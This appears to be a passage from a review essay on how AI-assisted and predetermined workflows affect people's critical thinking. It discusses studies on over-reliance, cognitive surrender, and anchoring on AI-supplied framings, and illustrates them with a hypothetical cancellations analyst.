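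Some parts of the theory have better support than others. According to Sutton and colleagues, most studies have tested the first phase, which is only a precondition for the harms in the other two, and researchers still have a limited understanding of how those harms arise. The second phase also gives employers a reason to use such systems, because it predicts that experts will make better decisions with a suitable system than alone.

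### Process management and patents

Benner and Tushman (2002), in *Process Management and Technological Innovation*, looked for a similar narrowing in whole companies. Process management means writing down how work gets done, improving it, and repeating the improved version with as little variation as possible. Benner and Tushman followed photography and paint firms over 20 years and measured each firm's adoption of the practice by its certifications under the ISO 9000 quality standards. They then looked at which earlier patents each firm's new patents cited. They classed patents that built mainly on knowledge the firm already used as exploitation, and those that drew on knowledge new to the firm as exploration.

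In both industries, firms with more process management produced more exploitative patents, both in number and as a share of their total. Benner and Tushman concluded that exploitation crowds out exploration. That may be right, but the share would also rise if a firm produced as many exploratory patents as before and simply added refinements. Firms were not assigned to ISO 9000 at random either, and a paint company that had already decided to perfect its existing paints would have had good reason to seek certification. Patents also measure what a firm invented, so they are only indirect evidence of what its employees asked.

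In *Creativity and Standardization*, a study of 90 teams of service technicians, Gilson and colleagues (2005) found that a team could benefit from both creativity and standard work practices. The standard practices affected how a team's creativity related to its performance and to customer satisfaction. This makes sense for repair work, because a technician who doesn't have to work out how to log a job has more time to investigate why the same machine keeps jamming. But these teams also had considerable authority over their own work, which many people who run a predetermined workflow lack.

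### Enabling and coercive procedures

*Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), by Paul Adler and Bryan Borys, had already offered a way to explain such mixed results. They argued that the effect of procedure depends on its type as well as its amount. A coercive procedure is meant to make reluctant employees comply, and any departure from its steps is suspect. An enabling procedure records what people have learned about doing the job and helps them do it. Adler and Borys named four features that distinguish enabling procedures, and each could apply to the cancellations workflow.

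| Feature | What it means | Coercive version | Enabling version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Users can fix or improve the procedure | Only the software team can change the six reasons | The analyst can add a seventh |
| Internal transparency | Users can see how it works and why | She sees totals for each reason | She sees the messages and why each got its label |
| Global transparency | Users can see how their part fits the whole | She sees only her own queue | She also sees prices, bills and what happens after an offer |
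| Flexibility | Users can depart from it | Offers go out automatically | She can hold the offers for a day |

Both versions prescribe the same steps, but the second lets the analyst reopen the question, so prescribing the steps does not by itself settle the question. It is less certain that she would reopen it in June. Repair and flexibility help someone who already suspects a problem, and a misframed case gives few signs of one because every step runs as it should. Global transparency looks more promising. If she saw on one screen that complaints about price had doubled while the price stayed at $50, she would have a discrepancy to explain.

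Workers' opinions are a poor guide to which type of procedure they have. Dowling and Leech (2014), in *A big 4 firm's use of information technology*, used internal documents and interviews to study a new audit system at one of the largest accounting firms. Many of its features could have served as coercive controls, but the auditors liked it and thought it helped them audit effectively. Sutton and colleagues read the same case less favourably, pointing out that new auditors felt empowered while experienced ones felt restricted. Reviewers, for example, could not go straight to the high-risk areas because they had to sign off every minor workpaper first. A novice might like such a system because it spares her from deciding where to look, and in that case her satisfaction is weak evidence of whether she still asks questions.

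### What carries over to AI workflows

The findings about ready-made categories and last year's answers depend least on old technology. A list of six reasons for cancelling is a checklist whether a person or an LLM applies it, and an AI report that starts from last month's report is much like a pre-filled workpaper. The findings about what long-term users know should also apply if the AI workflow takes over the work through which people used to learn about risks. An auditor who uses an LLM to format her notes doesn't lose that practice.

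Luchins's result applies less directly, because his participants stuck to the long method after practicing it themselves, while an analyst who presses a button gets no practice in sorting messages. The person who builds the workflows may be more at risk, because someone who has set up thirty systems for sorting messages could easily see the next problem as a sorting problem.

The findings about greyed-out buttons and compulsory sign-offs depend most on the software being rigid. Older audit systems could hardly flag a risk that nobody had programmed into them. An LLM can attach a note that 100 customers mention paying twice, and the analyst can ask it about double charges without waiting for someone to build a button. But a builder can easily lose this advantage by restricting the model's output to one of six labels. There is good reason to do this, because the step that writes the offers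 needs a label it can use.

Early accounts of AI in auditing conflict. Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, half of them audit partners, and heard that firms mostly keep AI tools to narrow tasks and leave their use optional, although a manager who declines to use one has to explain why. In *Exploring the Impact of Technology Dominance on Audit Professionalism*, Koreff, Baudot and Sutton (2023) heard from people who had been audited, who described junior auditors who lacked expertise and deferred to AI-enabled tools. Partners have an interest in sounding in control, and people who have just been audited may have an interest in finding fault with the auditor.

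## Over-reliance on an AI workflow

A junior auditor who defers to an AI tool does nothing wrong if the tool is right and is answering the right question. The argument's second premise is that workers also rely on AI workflows when they should question or overrule them. To test this, researchers need a way to distinguish appropriate reliance from over-reliance.

### Counting over-reliance

Researchers usually measure reliance by sorting an AI system's outputs into right and wrong. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that a worker follows, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that the worker rejects. A study needs both figures, because a worker who rejected everything would score zero for over-reliance.

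Suppose a workflow produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong. The worker follows 12 of the wrong ones, so her over-reliance is 60%. She rejects 8 of the right ones, so her under-reliance is 10%. If she corrects the 8 wrong outputs she catches but replaces the 8 right outputs she rejects with wrong ones, she ends up with 80 right outputs, as many as the workflow would have produced without her.

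Now suppose that 15 of the right answers she accepted belong to misframed cases, in which the workflow answered the wrong question correctly.

| Output | She follows | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 12 | 8 |
| Right answer to the right question | 57 | 8 |
| Right answer to the wrong question | 15 | 0 |

The number of harmful acceptances rises from 12 to 27, but her over-reliance stays at 60% because the standard measure counts the additional 15 as successes. If she had questioned all 15, her under-reliance would have risen from 10% to 29%, and a manager who looked only at these figures would have told her to trust the workflow more.

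In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out a similar gap. Someone who accepts a correct but mediocre answer may not have thought critically about it, yet strictly speaking she has not over-relied on the AI. Nearly all the experimental evidence on over-reliance is about wrong answers, so it applies more to the 12 cases than to the 15.

### Reasons for accepting an answer

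One reason the analyst in the cancellations example might approve June's report is that she has compared the workflow's labels with her own judgement for a year, found them reliable, and decided that her time is better spent elsewhere. In that case she is justified in delegating, even though it goes badly in June.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a system's output too much weight relative to other evidence. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a paper on students' use of generative AI, notes that people may accept the output of a competent-looking system even when it conflicts with what they know. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. A misframed case tends to produce errors of omission. For example, the cancellations workflow doesn't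 cover billing, so the analyst may not think to check it.

Complacency means monitoring a system less closely than it warrants, often after a long run of good results. An analyst who stopped opening the sample of messages in March because earlier samples had always been fine has become complacent.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, a person uses an aid but keeps reasoning. An analyst who lets the workflow count the complaints and then works out what the counts mean is offloading. She surrenders if she reads in the workflow's output that customers find the price too high and repeats this as her own conclusion without examining it.

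The company's records would look the same in every case, since they show only that she approved the report. Her reasons could also change over time. In Dunham (2026), *Is AI giving employees a distaste for effort?*, Shaw suggests that people slip into surrender because following the AI saves time or produces a good result, which reinforces the behavior until it becomes a habit. A workflow that is right eleven months out of twelve provides plenty of reinforcement. Gabriella Kellerman of Boston Consulting Group says in the same article that she has seen over-reliance on AI for specific tasks, but no evidence of a general distaste for effort.

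### The cognitive surrender experiments

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven riddles from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each riddle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known riddle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

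Some participants could choose to consult a chatbot while they worked, and they were free to ignore its suggestions. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the riddles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. In the terms above, their under-reliance was 7% and their over-reliance was 80%.

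The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because people without a chatbot also got more than half of the riddles wrong. Many of those who followed a wrong answer would have given that answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the influence. People answered 46% of riddles correctly without a chatbot and 32% when they could consult one that gave the wrong answer, a drop of about 14 percentage points. They consulted it on only 53% of those riddles, so if it made no difference on the rest, accuracy dropped by about 27 points on the riddles where they did consult it.

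The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the share of riddles that people answered correctly in the first and third experiments.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
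| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The bonus and feedback made people more discerning. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed slightly more of the right ones. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still did much worse than they could alone. Because the experiment combined the bonus with feedback, it can't show which of them helped. Office workers also rarely learn within seconds whether they were right. In a misframed case, such feedback would make things worse, because nearly every label in June would be marked correct.

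In the second experiment, half of the participants had only 30 seconds per riddle. Without the chatbot, this limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. With the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71% of riddles correctly when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. A reliable system therefore helps people in a hurry a great deal, but they also struggle to catch its mistakes.

The experiments clearly show that people often follow wrong answers, but it is less certain that they show surrender. Shaw and Nave count a participant as surrendering whenever she consults the chatbot and follows a wrong answer, which happened in 73% of the cases where it could have. But some participants may have worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. Trusting a chatbot is also reasonable if it usually solves such riddles, and most participants had little reason to suspect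 that half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". They also acknowledge that controlled experiments with one kind of puzzle may not generalise to everyday work.

### What knowledge workers report

Lee and colleagues studied real work, but had to rely on people's own accounts of it. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and asked each for three examples of how they used it, ideally one of creating something, one of finding or working with information, and one of getting advice. After removing vague and duplicate answers, they had 936 examples.

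For each example, respondents said whether they had thought critically, yes or no, and explained their answer. They rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in their own ability to do the task, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. They also said whether AI had made six mental activities take more or less effort: recalling facts, understanding ideas, applying them, analysing a problem, combining ideas and evaluating the result. These activities come from Bloom's taxonomy, a standard classification of learning goals.

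Respondents reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with roughly half the odds of critical thinking. For example, a 60% chance of thinking critically at one confidence level would correspond to about 43% at the next level up. Each extra point of confidence in doing the task oneself was associated with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output with about 36% higher odds, though the statistical evidence for these two links was weaker. General trust in AI had no detectable association with critical thinking, which suggests that trust in AI for the task at hand is what matters.

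Most respondents also said that AI reduced the effort of thinking. The share of examples that took less effort ranged from 55% for evaluating to 79% for understanding. In their written answers, respondents described spending less effort on finding information, solving problems and doing the task, and more on verifying information, fitting the AI's answer into their work and overseeing the result.

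The shift towards verification matters for misframed cases because checking an output can catch a wrong answer but will usually not catch a right answer to the wrong question. Of the 319 respondents, 125 described checking an output against clear criteria and 114 described comparing it with outside sources, but only six described forming a goal. The last figure may be too low, because Lee and colleagues introduced critical thinking to respondents with examples of inspecting an output, such as checking the tone of an email, verifying code and looking for bias in data insights. These examples may have prompted respondents to write about inspection.

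Some respondents who did not think critically gave reasons that had little to do with the AI. A sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, and someone who wrote marketing campaigns left the checking to another team. Others said they trusted the AI (83 respondents) or thought the task was trivial (55).

The survey can't establish that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People probably have the most confidence in AI on easy tasks, such as polishing a paragraph, which require less thought. Causation could also run the other way, because someone who checks carefully will find mistakes and lose confidence. The 59% also has no baseline, since Lee and colleagues didn't ask how often respondents think critically when they work without AI. They point out that "less effort" is ambiguous too. It could mean that people did the same thinking with more support, handed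 the thinking to the AI, thought less, or found the whole task easier.

Chat records don't depend on users remembering what they did. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* reports that when its model Claude produces something like a document or code, users are 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context. Identifying missing context is closer to exploratory questioning, since that context can change what the task is. But both differences are small, and the records don't show whether users test the code or reread the document after closing the chat.

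### Control over the goal

People may not question a workflow's frame if they believe they chose it. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who used generative AI in hiring. The recruiters said they made the final decisions. But AI also helped define the job, write interview rubrics and summarise what candidates had said, so it shaped the information the recruiters relied on.

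Suppose a company needs someone who can calm angry customers, and an AI-written rubric scores candidates on "strategic communication". A recruiter using the rubric could overrule every bad recommendation, and so not over-rely on the recommendations at all, but still hire the wrong person because she would be judging each candidate by the wrong standard.

Many of the recruiters also felt they had little choice about using AI. Their managers demanded it, applicants were using it, and they needed to keep up their productivity. Yet they reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues did not compare hiring decisions made with and without AI, so the interviews can't show whether AI-written rubrics changed who got a job. They also contacted 560 people on LinkedIn to get 19 of their 22 interviews, and the few who agreed may differ from those who didn't.

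Records of conversations are more reassuring. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 638 publicly available conversations between people and LLMs about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The study used LLMs to break each goal into small requirements, such as including a rest stop after lunch in a plan for a day in New York, and to trace who introduced or prompted each one. People did 75–89% of the goal shaping, depending on the task, while the models did almost all the execution.

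The models rarely set the overall goal, but they contributed many of the specific requirements, and in data analysis they eventually added more than the users did. These details can matter as much as the goal. If an analyst asks a model to sort cancellations by reason, she sets the goal, but the model may propose the six categories that leave out the billing fault.

Vague requests give a model more room to do this. Kim and colleagues ran simulations in which one LLM played the user and another the assistant. When the simulated user could leave its requests vague, the share of requirements that came from the assistant rose from 31% to 70%. Real users may behave differently.

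Agents contributed far fewer requirements than chatbots (6% versus 47% in data analysis). Agents may leave more of the goal to the user, and they may also make choices without announcing them, which an analysis of conversations could easily miss. In the simulations, most of the agents' messages reported work they had already finished.

Kim and colleagues asked ten people to plan a trip with an LLM, rate each side's contribution, and rate it again after seeing an analysis of the conversation. Participants lowered the rating of their own share of the execution by 1.8 points on a five-point scale, but raised the rating of their own goal shaping by 0.2 points on average. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* cites this work as evidence that users overestimate their own contributions. The execution ratings support that reading, but the study doesn't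 show that people overestimate how much they shape the goal.

### Confidence and understanding

Working with AI can also make people overconfident. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who received more wrong answers from the chatbot were not detectably less confident.

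*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) found a similar mismatch between how much people felt they understood and how much they had learned. The researchers assigned 85 participants at European universities to one of four chatbots. The participants used it to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. Those with a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. A version that gave guided hints produced the largest learning gains, so the mismatch depends partly on how a tool works.

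Despite the paper's title, these participants were doing students' tasks, and an employee who needs a finished report may not mind learning little from it. The result is more relevant to whether she notices a problem. If she already feels she understands June's cancellations, she may not notice the kind of gap in her knowledge that Loewenstein thought makes people curious.

Confidence is still a somewhat useful guide to accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every riddle, and a rating 10 points higher went with 22% greater odds of being right. Someone who checks only the answers she feels unsure about will therefore catch some errors but miss any in the answers she feels sure about.

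### Saving attention for the cases that need it

Defenders of AI workflows can reply that nobody has time to question everything, so following a reliable workflow saves attention for the cases that need it. The worked example supports them. If the worker spends six minutes on each of her 100 outputs, she spends ten hours and gets 80 right answers, the same number she would have had if she had accepted everything without looking. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy.

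The reply assumes that she can tell which cases need attention. The participants who received a bonus and feedback showed that this is partly true for ordinary errors, but it is less plausible for misframed cases. People in Lee and colleagues' survey skipped critical thinking when a task seemed trivial, which is sensible if it is trivial. But sorting cancellation messages seems trivial in June too, and nothing about the task suggests looking there for a billing fault.

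The reply also assumes that people will spend the attention they save on something better. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* cites a large field experiment in which AI saved knowledge workers time but did not detectably change their mix of tasks. They might have asked better questions within the same tasks, but there was no sign that they moved on to different work. Employers may not encourage such a move, either. Shaw told Dunham that an employee who over-relies on AI can look better on paper than a colleague who uses more of their own judgement.

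The reply is most convincing if the worker changes what she checks. Suppose the cancellations analyst stops checking labels and instead spends half an hour each month comparing the totals with the company's prices and bills. She accepts every wrong label, so her measured over-reliance is 100%, but in June she would be more likely to find the billing fault than the analyst who carefully checked 40 messages.

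## How AI help changes the way people frame problems

The third premise of the argument against predetermined workflows is that people who rely on them ask fewer or narrower questions. Whether questions get narrower is easier to study than whether people ask fewer of them, because researchers can give every participant the same material and compare what each one thinks the problem is.

Few researchers have studied how AI help changes the way people frame problems. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) examined 61 studies of people generating ideas with LLMs. Of the 59 that had a stage for defining the scope of the task, 53 left that stage to the researchers or organisers, so participants had little chance to change the problem.

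Four randomised experiments come closer to studying framing directly. Two asked participants to define the problem. The other two gave participants a set problem and measured the arguments or ideas they produced, so they bear on framing less directly.

### Designers asked for a new frame

Shin and colleagues ran the most direct test. People with design experience reframed everyday problems, such as how an office can keep its tradition of eating lunch together when it has grown too big to agree on a restaurant. Participants wrote each frame in the form "if the problem of X is approached as if it were Y" and added the kind of solution it would lead to. One of the better frames treated the choice of restaurant as a game in which employees earn points for joining outings. A novel but less useful one had colleagues eat at their desks and talk over Zoom.

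Of the 280 people in the final sample, 62 worked alone. The rest used OpenAI's model GPT-4o in one of three ways:

- **Free-form (58 people):** they chatted with the model however they liked.
- **Direct (72 people):** they pressed a button and the model produced finished frames.
- **Structured (88 people):** they pressed buttons that took them through Dorst's nine steps, and the model filled in each step before suggesting frames.

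The expert raters found no detectable difference in novelty or usefulness between any of the groups. People who used the model thought it was helpful, but 93 of the 218 said they had trouble building on its ideas, most often because the ideas weren't novel. One had a "nagging feeling" that the model couldn't grasp why the lunch tradition mattered.

This result will disappoint anyone who hoped AI would help people reframe problems, but it doesn't support the third premise either, because the frames were no worse. The experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but it could easily have missed a small gain or loss.

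Shin and colleagues also concluded that the model widened the gap between more and less competent designers. They gave everyone a five-question quiz about reframing and classed the 79 people who got at least three right as experts. Experts' frames were 12.5% more novel than novices' among people who used the model (p = 0.01), but the gap was not statistically significant among people who worked alone. One possible reason is that novices accept the model's first suggestions while experts reject or improve them.

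That conclusion is less certain than the main result. Only 18 of the people who worked alone were experts, so the study could have missed a gap of the same size among people working alone. Shin and colleagues report no direct test of whether the gap was larger with the model than without it. They also excluded people who had access to the model but didn't use it. Those people may have been unusually confident about reframing, which would make the remaining groups less comparable.

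A bigger limitation for the third premise is that the instructions told everyone to look for a new frame. The experiment shows how well people reframe with AI when asked to. The analyst who reads the cancellations report in June has no such instruction and may not think to look for a new frame.

### Help before and after stating the problem

*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* (Wu, Kim and Lin, 2026), an INSEAD working paper, reports a trial with 305 MBA students that varied when they could use an LLM. Kim, Lin and Wu (2024) had registered the design in advance in *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*. Under that plan, each student would read a short case about a company with falling profits, write down the likely causes, list the company's strategic options and choose the best. One group would work without an LLM, another would use one for both the causes and the options, and a third only for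 the options.

LLM help increased the number of options students came up with. But when students had the LLM while still formulating the problem, their strategic focus fell. The researchers did not see this fall among students who used the LLM only afterwards.

Strategic focus appears to be the share of a student's options that are strategic rather than operational. According to the registration, two coders who did not know which group a student was in would classify each option. Broadly, a strategic option changes what business the company is in, for example by leaving a market or entering a new one. An operational option improves how the company runs its present business, for example by renegotiating with a supplier.

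A student can explore more options even as the share of them that are strategic falls. Suppose she lists four options when working alone, three of them strategic, so her focus is 75%. With an LLM she lists ten, five of them strategic. Her focus falls to 50%, but she has considered more options of both kinds.

The operational options may also be the right ones. In the cancellations example, the best proposal in June is to repair the billing system. That option is clearly operational, so an analyst who proposed it would lower her strategic focus.

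On the other hand, a fall in focus might reflect real narrowing. If the company's profits are falling because its market is disappearing, ten ways to cut costs all miss the cause. A fall in the number of strategic options, not just their share, would be better evidence of narrowing.

A change in how people see a problem may not change their decisions. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people evaluated startups with or without an LLM and with or without a time limit. Both the LLM and the time limit changed people's mental representations, the simplified picture of the problem they worked from. Neither detectably changed how well people predicted which option would succeed.

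### Early and late access

The INSEAD result suggests that AI help affects people differently before and after they form a view. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested timing more thoroughly. Their 393 participants played members of a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to deal with part of the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants received seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs and a campaign group's pamphlet, and had to write an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer.

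Half of the conditions allowed 10 minutes and half allowed 30. People in a pilot study with no time limit took about 20 minutes on average. A GPT-4o chatbot loaded with all the documents was available for the first third of the time, the final third, all of it or none of it.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness. They lost points for invented facts, writing errors and repetition. An LLM scored the essays, and one of the researchers checked 100 of them by hand and found reasonably good agreement. The table gives the average scores, with standard errors in brackets. The true average is probably within two standard errors of the figure shown.

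| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 (0.47) | 4.51 (0.41) | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 (0.41) | 4.71 (0.41) | 1.22 |
| Final third only | 1.86 (0.41) | 5.77 (0.42) | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 (0.41) | 5.76 (0.41) | 3.01 |

When people had 10 minutes, those with early access to the chatbot scored 1.9 points higher than those with late access, or roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. Late access seems to have come too late to help, since 38% of that group said they used the chatbot little or not at all. But neither early nor continuous access was clearly better than having no chatbot.

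With 30 minutes, the order reversed, and people with early access scored 1.25 points (about 0.4 standard deviations) lower than people with no chatbot. Based on a rough calculation from the standard errors, allowing for the number of comparisons, the true difference could be anywhere from a quarter of a point in favour of early access to about 2.75 points against it. No difference in essay scores between the 30-minute groups was statistically significant. The claim in the paper's abstract that access from the start "impaired" performance when time was sufficient is too strong for the essay scores.

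There is much stronger evidence that the effect of starting with the chatbot depends on how much time people have. People who started without it gained three or four points from the extra 20 minutes, while people who started with it gained about one. If the effect didn't depend on time, a pattern this strong would turn up in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

The 30-minute group with early access lost the chatbot after 10 minutes and then had 20 minutes alone with the documents, as long as the late-access group had before its chatbot appeared. Yet their essays contained only 0.28 more valid arguments that the chatbot had not given them than the essays of the 10-minute group with early access. The equivalent increase was 1.80 for late access and 2.10 for no chatbot.

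Few people pasted in the chatbot's text. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start mostly said they used it to check facts, clear up confusion or summarise documents. Most teachers and managers would approve of these uses, so if early access does limit people's thinking, it may do so even when they use the chatbot responsibly.

With 30 minutes, people who had late access to the chatbot also argued less one-sidedly than people who worked alone. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer, which was 3.42 with late access and 4.41 with no chatbot. The gap was statistically significant, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added about two arguments in its favour after they consulted the chatbot, so AI help broadened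 the question for them.

This experiment has one scenario, in which the council can only accept or reject an offer. The scoring used a predetermined list of valid arguments, so a participant who asked whether the city could demand a better offer might have received no credit, even though that question could change the task.

### More ideas and more varied ideas

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with a short training in causal reasoning. In November 2025, 1,053 first-year undergraduates at a European university wrote up to 180 words of advice on how to get more alumni to know about the university's merchandise shop and buy from it. Some had ChatGPT (GPT-4o), some had the training, some had both and some had neither.

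The training was a 12-question game that taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold and state when it would not. For example, a student might write that a stall at reunions will raise sales because alumni feel nostalgic there, and that the plan will fail if most attendees already own a sweatshirt. The other students played a similar game without the lesson.

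Twenty master's students scored the advice from 1 to 5 using a detailed marketing rubric, with three scoring each answer. The table shows the effects of ChatGPT alone and training alone, each compared with having neither. SD means standard deviation.

| Outcome | ChatGPT | Causal training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Up 0.86 points, from 2.09 | No gain, perhaps a slight fall |
| Number of ideas | Up more than 0.5 SD | Smaller rise |
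| Variety of ideas within an answer | Small rise | Up about 0.5 SD |
| Distance from other students' answers | No detectable change | Clear rise |
| Coherent chain of reasoning | Up about 0.45 SD | Up about 0.15 SD |
| Explanation of why the advice would work | No gain | Up about 0.55 SD |
| Conditions under which it would fail | No gain | Up about 0.85 SD |

ChatGPT made the advice much better by the raters' standards and brought it closer to what a marketing professor, the shop's manager and an expert alumnus had recommended in interviews. Better prose did not account for all of the improvement, since 0.36 of the 0.86 points remained after Asirvatham and colleagues adjusted for the number and variety of ideas, the reasoning and the writing style.

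ChatGPT gave students more ideas without detectably making their answers more alike. It didn't make the answers more distinctive, though, as causal training did. Students who had both ChatGPT and the training kept that gain in variety.

Raters gave lower scores to answers that differed more from the typical answer, and to answers that explained why the advice would work or when it would fail. An employer who marks work against a similar rubric gives employees a reason to stay within the usual range of ideas, whether or not they use AI.

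The result deserves some caution. The researchers assigned whole classes to conditions, and there were only 13 classes, so one lively class could have noticeably affected the result. They also told the trained students to apply the lesson, so it is unclear whether any would have done so unprompted a month later. Four of the paper's twelve authors worked for OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. The assigned problem was to raise awareness and sales. A student who asked whether alumni wanted university merchandise at all would have been exploring the problem, but the rubric did not cover that question.

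### Anchoring and its rivals

The leading explanation for the timing effects is anchoring, in which the first number, idea or frame a person meets pulls their later thinking towards it. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* proposes that using an LLM during problem formulation creates anchors that limit the later search for options. Zhi and colleagues suggest that their participants who used AI early became anchored too.

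*Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) cites a study in which an AI image generator made people fixate more on an initial example. In another study it cites, writers' ideas resembled an LLM's suggestions more closely if they used it from the beginning than if they first worked alone. The paper adds that AI help can interrupt an attempt that was about to lead to a different result, as when a model supplies a usable sentence while a writer is still working out how her observations fit together.

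Something similar could happen to the cancellations analyst. If she first sees a chart in June with 190 customers under "price", her next questions will probably be about price. She might ask whether a competitor has cut its fees or whether a 20% discount is enough. If she started by reading thirty of the messages instead, she would probably come across a customer who had paid twice.

The evidence for anchoring is circumstantial, however. The INSEAD researchers inferred anchoring as a good explanation of results they already had, and other explanations fit at least some of the findings.

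People may read less when a chatbot can read for them. In the 30-minute condition, people with continuous access looked at 2.4 documents on average while writing, compared with 3.6 for people with no chatbot. They later recalled the main ideas of about two documents instead of three, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps they had fewer arguments of their own because they knew less about the dispute, regardless of what the chatbot had suggested first.

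They may also have stopped early because they had something good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* notes that Sabbah and Li interpret accepting the first problem a model identifies as satisficing, and that in their example further dialogue with the model revises the frame. Someone who has satisficed needs a reason to continue, but that remedy may not work for anchoring, because an anchored person might continue for an hour and stay close to where she began.

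*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* suggests two further possible explanations. People who used the LLM had more information than they could easily handle, and they felt less ownership of their understanding of the problem. An overloaded student might list the options that come most easily, which are often operational rather than strategic.

The INSEAD researchers found no fall in strategic focus among students who used an LLM only for the options. This makes it less likely that the fall among other students came just from the LLM adding many operational options to their lists, since that would have affected both groups.

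An experiment could separate some of these explanations by varying the first frame. Some students could receive an LLM response that treats the company's falling profits as a pricing problem, while others receive one that treats them as a distribution problem. If students anchor on the first frame, their later options should follow whichever one they received. If they instead do worse because they read less, they should have fewer good options of every kind. Another group could receive the same frames in a colleague's memo. Auditors who start from last year's workpapers make a similar mistake without any AI, so the memo might have as strong an effect as the LLM. None of the four experiments included these comparisons.

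Anchoring on an AI's frame is harmful only when that frame is wrong. A new analyst who starts from a correct frame will get further than an analyst who spends the morning developing a wrong one, and a colleague who knows the business would usually give her a frame too.

### Stronger models and fixed workflows

Three of the four experiments used GPT-4o. The registration for the INSEAD trial does not name a model, but the sessions were scheduled for February 2024, before GPT-4o came out. Some of these results may not hold for the much stronger models released since. Shin and colleagues' participants complained mainly that the model's frames were unoriginal, and a better model could offer more original ones.

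Better models won't necessarily remove the effects of timing. People have even less reason to open the documents if the summary is excellent, and a more convincing first framing of the problem may be harder to abandon. Researchers would need to repeat the experiments with better models to find out.

All four experiments are also mostly about AI help, not about predetermined workflows, which give people fewer openings to question the task.

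Shin and colleagues' direct and structured conditions come closest to a fixed workflow, because participants pressed buttons that ran prompts written in advance. These participants' frames were no worse than those of people who worked alone or chatted freely, which is some evidence against the idea that fixed steps narrow people's thinking. But participants could reject everything the model produced, and they knew their job was to find a new frame. They could also ask the model to try again, and nearly all of those in the structured condition did so at least once.

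Research on fixed structures without AI has found mixed results. *Discovering Alternative Strategies*, another INSEAD working paper, reports four randomised experiments with 1,033 MBA students and executives and 1,000 managers. Participants used frameworks that showed the main dimensions of a strategic choice and helped people combine them into distinct alternatives. The frameworks broadened the alternatives people considered but also made different people's alternatives more similar. The benefits weakened when people had to divide their attention among several frameworks.

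The six reasons for cancelling could work in the same way. A new analyst can learn from them that some customers leave because their own business has closed, but every analyst in the company sees the same list. So a predetermined workflow could help each person consider more possibilities and still lead a whole department to overlook the same ones.

A predetermined workflow is closer in timing to early access than to late access, because it usually frames the problem before the worker has looked at the case. If Zhi and colleagues' results carry over, an analyst who has ten minutes for June's cancellations should open the report right away, but one who has the whole afternoon may do better to read some of the messages first.

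## Curiosity, motivation and persistence

An analyst with a whole afternoon to study June's cancellations will read some of the messages first only if she wants to. Critics of predetermined workflows fear that relying on AI makes people less inclined to do this. They cite evidence for three separate claims: that people ask fewer questions while using AI, that they find later work without AI duller, and that they give up on such work sooner. Each could be true without the others. For example, someone might find work without AI dull but still ask as many questions as before, or ask a chatbot many questions a day but give up quickly on a problem it can't solve.

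### Why cheap answers might encourage questions

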